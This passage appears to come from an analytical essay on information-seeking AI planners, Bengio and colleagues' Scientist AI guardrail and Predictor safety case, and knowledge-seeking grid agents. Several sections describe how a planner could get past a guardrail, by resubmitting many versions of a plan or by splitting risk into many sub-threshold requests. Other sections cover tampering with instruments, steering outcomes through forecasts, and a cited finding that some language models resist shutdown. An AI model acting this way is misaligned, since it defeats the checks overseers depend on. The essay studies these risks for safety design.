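The estimator's target is the logarithm of the result's probability under the drawn theory divided by its overall probability. "No effect" has a probability of 0.9 under enzyme A and 0.5 overall, so the target is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. One time in ten the draw gives "effect" instead, and the target is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. The average over many draws is 0.53 bits, the test's expected information gain.

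Scientist AI would also act as a *guardrail*. It would estimate the probability that a proposal violates at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and reject the proposal if that probability is too high.

### Does the ceiling do any work in this design?

Bengio and colleagues describe the generator without relying on a ceiling on information gain, and a ceiling would not make its requests more modest. Suppose the generator proposes each experiment with a probability proportional to its expected gain, the simplest version of their rule, and the laboratory can either repeat its 90% test or borrow a neighbour's instrument for a 99% test.

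| | Before any test | After eight results for enzyme A |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain, 90% test | 0.53 bits | 0.06 millionths of a bit |
| Expected gain, 99% test | 0.92 bits | 0.15 millionths of a bit |
| Chance that the generator proposes the 99% test | 63% | 72% |

After eight results for enzyme A, the generator is slightly more likely than before to request the neighbour's instrument, although either test would yield less than a millionth of a bit. The ceiling shrinks both gains, but the generator's choice depends on their ratio.

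Other features of the design limit what the generator can get. It rates one experiment at a time, so, like any greedy planner, it gives no credit for breeding a better cell line. Bengio and colleagues also want each query to go to a fresh copy of the system with no memory of earlier queries, so the system has no continuing project to save up resources for. Most importantly, the generator only makes proposals. It can still propose an experiment that uses a large instrument, but a person has to agree to use it. The guardrail might not block such a proposal, because it screens for harm and not for expense.

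The ceiling could still help the people who run the laboratory. The estimator's figures are in bits, so they can see when even the best experiment is worth less than its reagents cost. They can also use the ceiling to catch errors. The generator learns from an imperfect estimator, so it will tend to favour experiments whose gain is overestimated. An estimate of four bits for an experiment on a one-bit question must be wrong. Capping each estimate at the remaining uncertainty would remove the worst of these errors, but it would not catch an estimate of 0.9 bits for a worthless experiment on the same question.

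### Tampering with the source of information

Bengio and colleagues warn that a system that designs real experiments to reduce uncertainty might try to tamper with the sources of its information gain. They would exclude such tampering from the scope of an experiment and treat the AI's own computations as outside the imagined world in which the experiment takes place. In that world, a plan to change the AI's code or memory has nothing to act on, so it brings no information gain.

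This would deal with a planner that erases a result to learn it again, but interference with instruments is harder to handle. In the earlier harm recorder example, breaking the instrument would be both tampering and an informative experiment. The designers would have to decide which kinds of interference count, and the ceiling would not help them, because a bit from a broken recorder raises the score as much as a bit from a cell culture.

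### A predictor that doesn't try to find out

LawZero, a nonprofit with Yoshua Bengio as its scientific director, is developing Scientist AI. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a system that neither performs experiments nor desires any understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. If two theories fit the past data equally well, the system averages their predictions and doesn't look for an experiment that would separate them.

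Such a system would report even odds for enzymes A and B and stop there. No test has any value to it, not even the first, so a bound on total information gain would have no effect.

The 2025 generator does look for experiments that separate theories. The two descriptions are consistent if people add experiment selection as a tool on top of a system that only predicts. It then matters whether a safety argument covers the predictor or the selection tool.

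In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a formal argument about one part, the Predictor. This network takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. They would train it to match the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for a fixed set of data. Its loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is zero only when the match is perfect.

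This loss cannot fall below zero, and more computing power should keep bringing it closer to zero. Like the imperfect drug test, the training objective is therefore bounded but possibly never satiated. This is harmless here because the training procedure only adjusts the network's internal numbers and cannot acquire more computers.

The loss can also reach zero while a question is still open. If the data leave even odds between the two enzymes, the Predictor gets a perfect score by answering 50%, and resolving the question would not improve that score. An information-seeking planner with the same data could still gain one bit.

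### Consequence invariance

A predictor can affect the world if people act on its forecasts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who wants to forecast the World Cup accurately. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. LawZero's remedy is *consequence invariance*, which means that nothing in training may depend on the consequences of the predictor's answers.

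Bengio and colleagues describe a case where a system can steer an outcome while forecasting it accurately. A number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The chance that it moves up equals the system's latest forecast, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is correct. The system could forecast 75% whenever the number is below ten and 25% whenever it is above ten. The number would then drift to ten and stay near it.

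Bengio and colleagues rule this out with a symmetry. A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat two futures alike if they differ only by a change that leaves the past and the prior's probabilities as they were, such as swapping "up" and "down" throughout. If its forecasts push the number up at −5, they must push it down equally hard at +5. A predictor that steers towards ten fails because it pushes up at both points. They acknowledge that a predictor that steers towards zero passes, since the swap leaves zero unchanged. They require this symmetry of the training process but not of every partly trained network, which will make lopsided errors.

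An information-seeking planner is neutral in a narrower sense. Its objective doesn't favor the drug blocking enzyme A over enzyme B, but it does favor outcomes in which its reagents arrive. Training a network on whole campaigns would reward it for the consequences of its own choices, including choices that secure more reagents. Bengio and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't cover a predictor trained on feedback from its own actions.

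### Why the safety case stops at the Predictor

The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The designers first specify a harmful event. In one of the paper's examples, the system concentrates money, computing power or political influence in a single actor beyond some limit. A Predictor is dangerous if using it, with a guardrail in place, raises the probability of that event by more than an allowed amount.

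The proof groups possible Predictors by their loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's dangerous share. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most C × R. If at most one in a billion Predictors in any group is dangerous before training, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

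Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would need many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 users, with 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. The guardrail would have to make 10,000 errors in the same direction to let the harm happen. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be one in 10 to the power 20,000. They call this number illustrative because real errors may not be independent. They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. They concede that nobody can calculate either quantity directly, and that they have not shown that R is small in any specific scenario.

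The theorem does not cover an agent that uses the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues note that a system can be an agent even if the Predictor inside it is not, and they leave safety cases for such systems to future work. LawZero's press release for the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), also lists one-off honest mistakes and deliberate misuse among the things the theorem does not cover, and describes agentic extensions as a current research direction.

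An experiment planner shows why the exclusion matters. In the chatbot example, nothing coordinates the 10,000 errors. But a planner trying to gain the laboratory next door could submit 1,000 versions of its plan, and a guardrail that wrongly approves 1% of them would let about ten through. The planner's search would find the guardrail's mistakes even if the guardrail had no stake in the outcome.

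Many small requests can also add up to a large effect even if each looks acceptable, as Bengio and colleagues recognise. Their guardrail withholds an output if it would raise the log-odds of harm (the natural logarithm of the odds) by a set amount compared with staying silent. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and a planner makes 50 requests for equipment that each add 0.09. If the increases add up, a 1% chance of harm becomes 48%, although the guardrail approved every request. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among all outputs but leave the details for later. Such a budget would limit the planner even when a ceiling on information gain did not.

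### Knowledge-seeking agents on a grid

Some simulated agents maximise information gain. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter implemented AIXI and several related agents, including three kinds of knowledge-seeking agent, in a single program. Until then, researchers had studied these agents only through theorems, apart from one earlier implementation of AIXI.

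The agents move around a square grid whose tiles are empty, walls or reward dispensers. At each step an agent can move in one of four directions or stand still, and it sees only which neighbouring tiles are walls. It loses one point for walking over an empty tile and ten for bumping into a wall. A dispenser gives 100 points with some fixed probability but is otherwise identical to an empty tile. A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't value the points themselves, but it learns something about the grid from receiving them.

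How much the agent has left to learn depends on which of two models it uses. In the *location model*, it knows the map and the payout probability but not where the dispenser is. A ten-by-ten grid has at most 100 hypotheses, so at most 6.6 bits of entropy. Empty tiles never give a payout, so a single payout identifies the dispenser and reduces the entropy to zero. Every action then has an expected information gain of zero, as for the drug planner after its three perfect tests, and the tie-breaking rule determines where the agent goes next.

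In the *tile model*, the agent is also unsure about the walls, the number of dispensers and how often each one gives a reward. Even with only two kinds of tile, a six-by-six grid has 2³⁶ possible maps, about 70 billion, which was more than Aslanides and colleagues could hold in memory. Their agent instead keeps separate beliefs about each tile.

A payout probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so learning it is like measuring the drug's binding strength. If all values start out equally likely, 100 steps on one tile yield about 2.7 bits about its payout probability and 10,000 steps yield about 6.0, and the total grows without bound as steps are added. An agent scored on learning these probabilities can therefore always gain more by staying on a tile longer. The same grid can satiate one information-seeking agent and not another, depending on what each agent's designers leave it to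 learn.

An agent on the grid can also look satiated when it isn't. These agents replan at every step by sampling possible futures up to a limited number of steps ahead. If an agent looks six steps ahead and the nearest unfamiliar tile is ten steps away, every plan it considers scores close to zero. It may then wander as if it had finished, even though much of the grid is unexplored.

Resource-seeking could hardly have appeared in these worlds, because the agent has no rivals, nobody can switch it off, and no tile gives it more time, better sight or more computing power. The closest it comes to preparatory work, such as breeding a better cell line, is crossing familiar tiles to reach unfamiliar ones.

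### Access to resources

The table compares the systems described above with the network from *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening*, which takes the whole sequence into account when choosing each experiment.

| System | What it is meant to achieve | What it can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI's generator | Informative single experiments | A proposal for people to consider |
| LawZero's Predictor | A match with the posterior for fixed data | Nothing beyond a probability |
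| Information-seeking agent on a grid | Information gain over future steps | Moving or standing still |
| Screening network | Information gain over a sequence | The next experiment |

None of these systems maximises information gain over a whole campaign with open-ended access to resources. The grid agent and the screening network have nearly the right objective, but they cannot order equipment, rent computers or ask for more time. If they never seek resources, that does not show that a ceiling would restrain a planner that could. These systems also provide no evidence that such a planner would take over laboratories. That prediction still depends on reasoning from the planner's objective.

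Some evidence about resources comes from AI systems with other objectives. Bengio and colleagues cite work by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, who found that some leading language models resist being shut down when their tasks are incomplete. A planner with tests left to run is in a similar position, since it also needs to stay on to finish. But the finding is about general-purpose language models, and their tasks could be finished, whereas a planner may face a question on which every further test adds a little certainty.

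The grid world could test the ceiling directly if each agent had a limited number of steps and one added tile supplied more. With the location model, an agent that is short of time should head for that tile until it has seen a payout, and then have no reason to visit it again. With the tile model, it should keep going back. After 100 steps on one dispenser, another 100 would yield about half a bit more. Subtracting 0.01 bits for each step should make the agent stop studying any one tile after about 70 steps.
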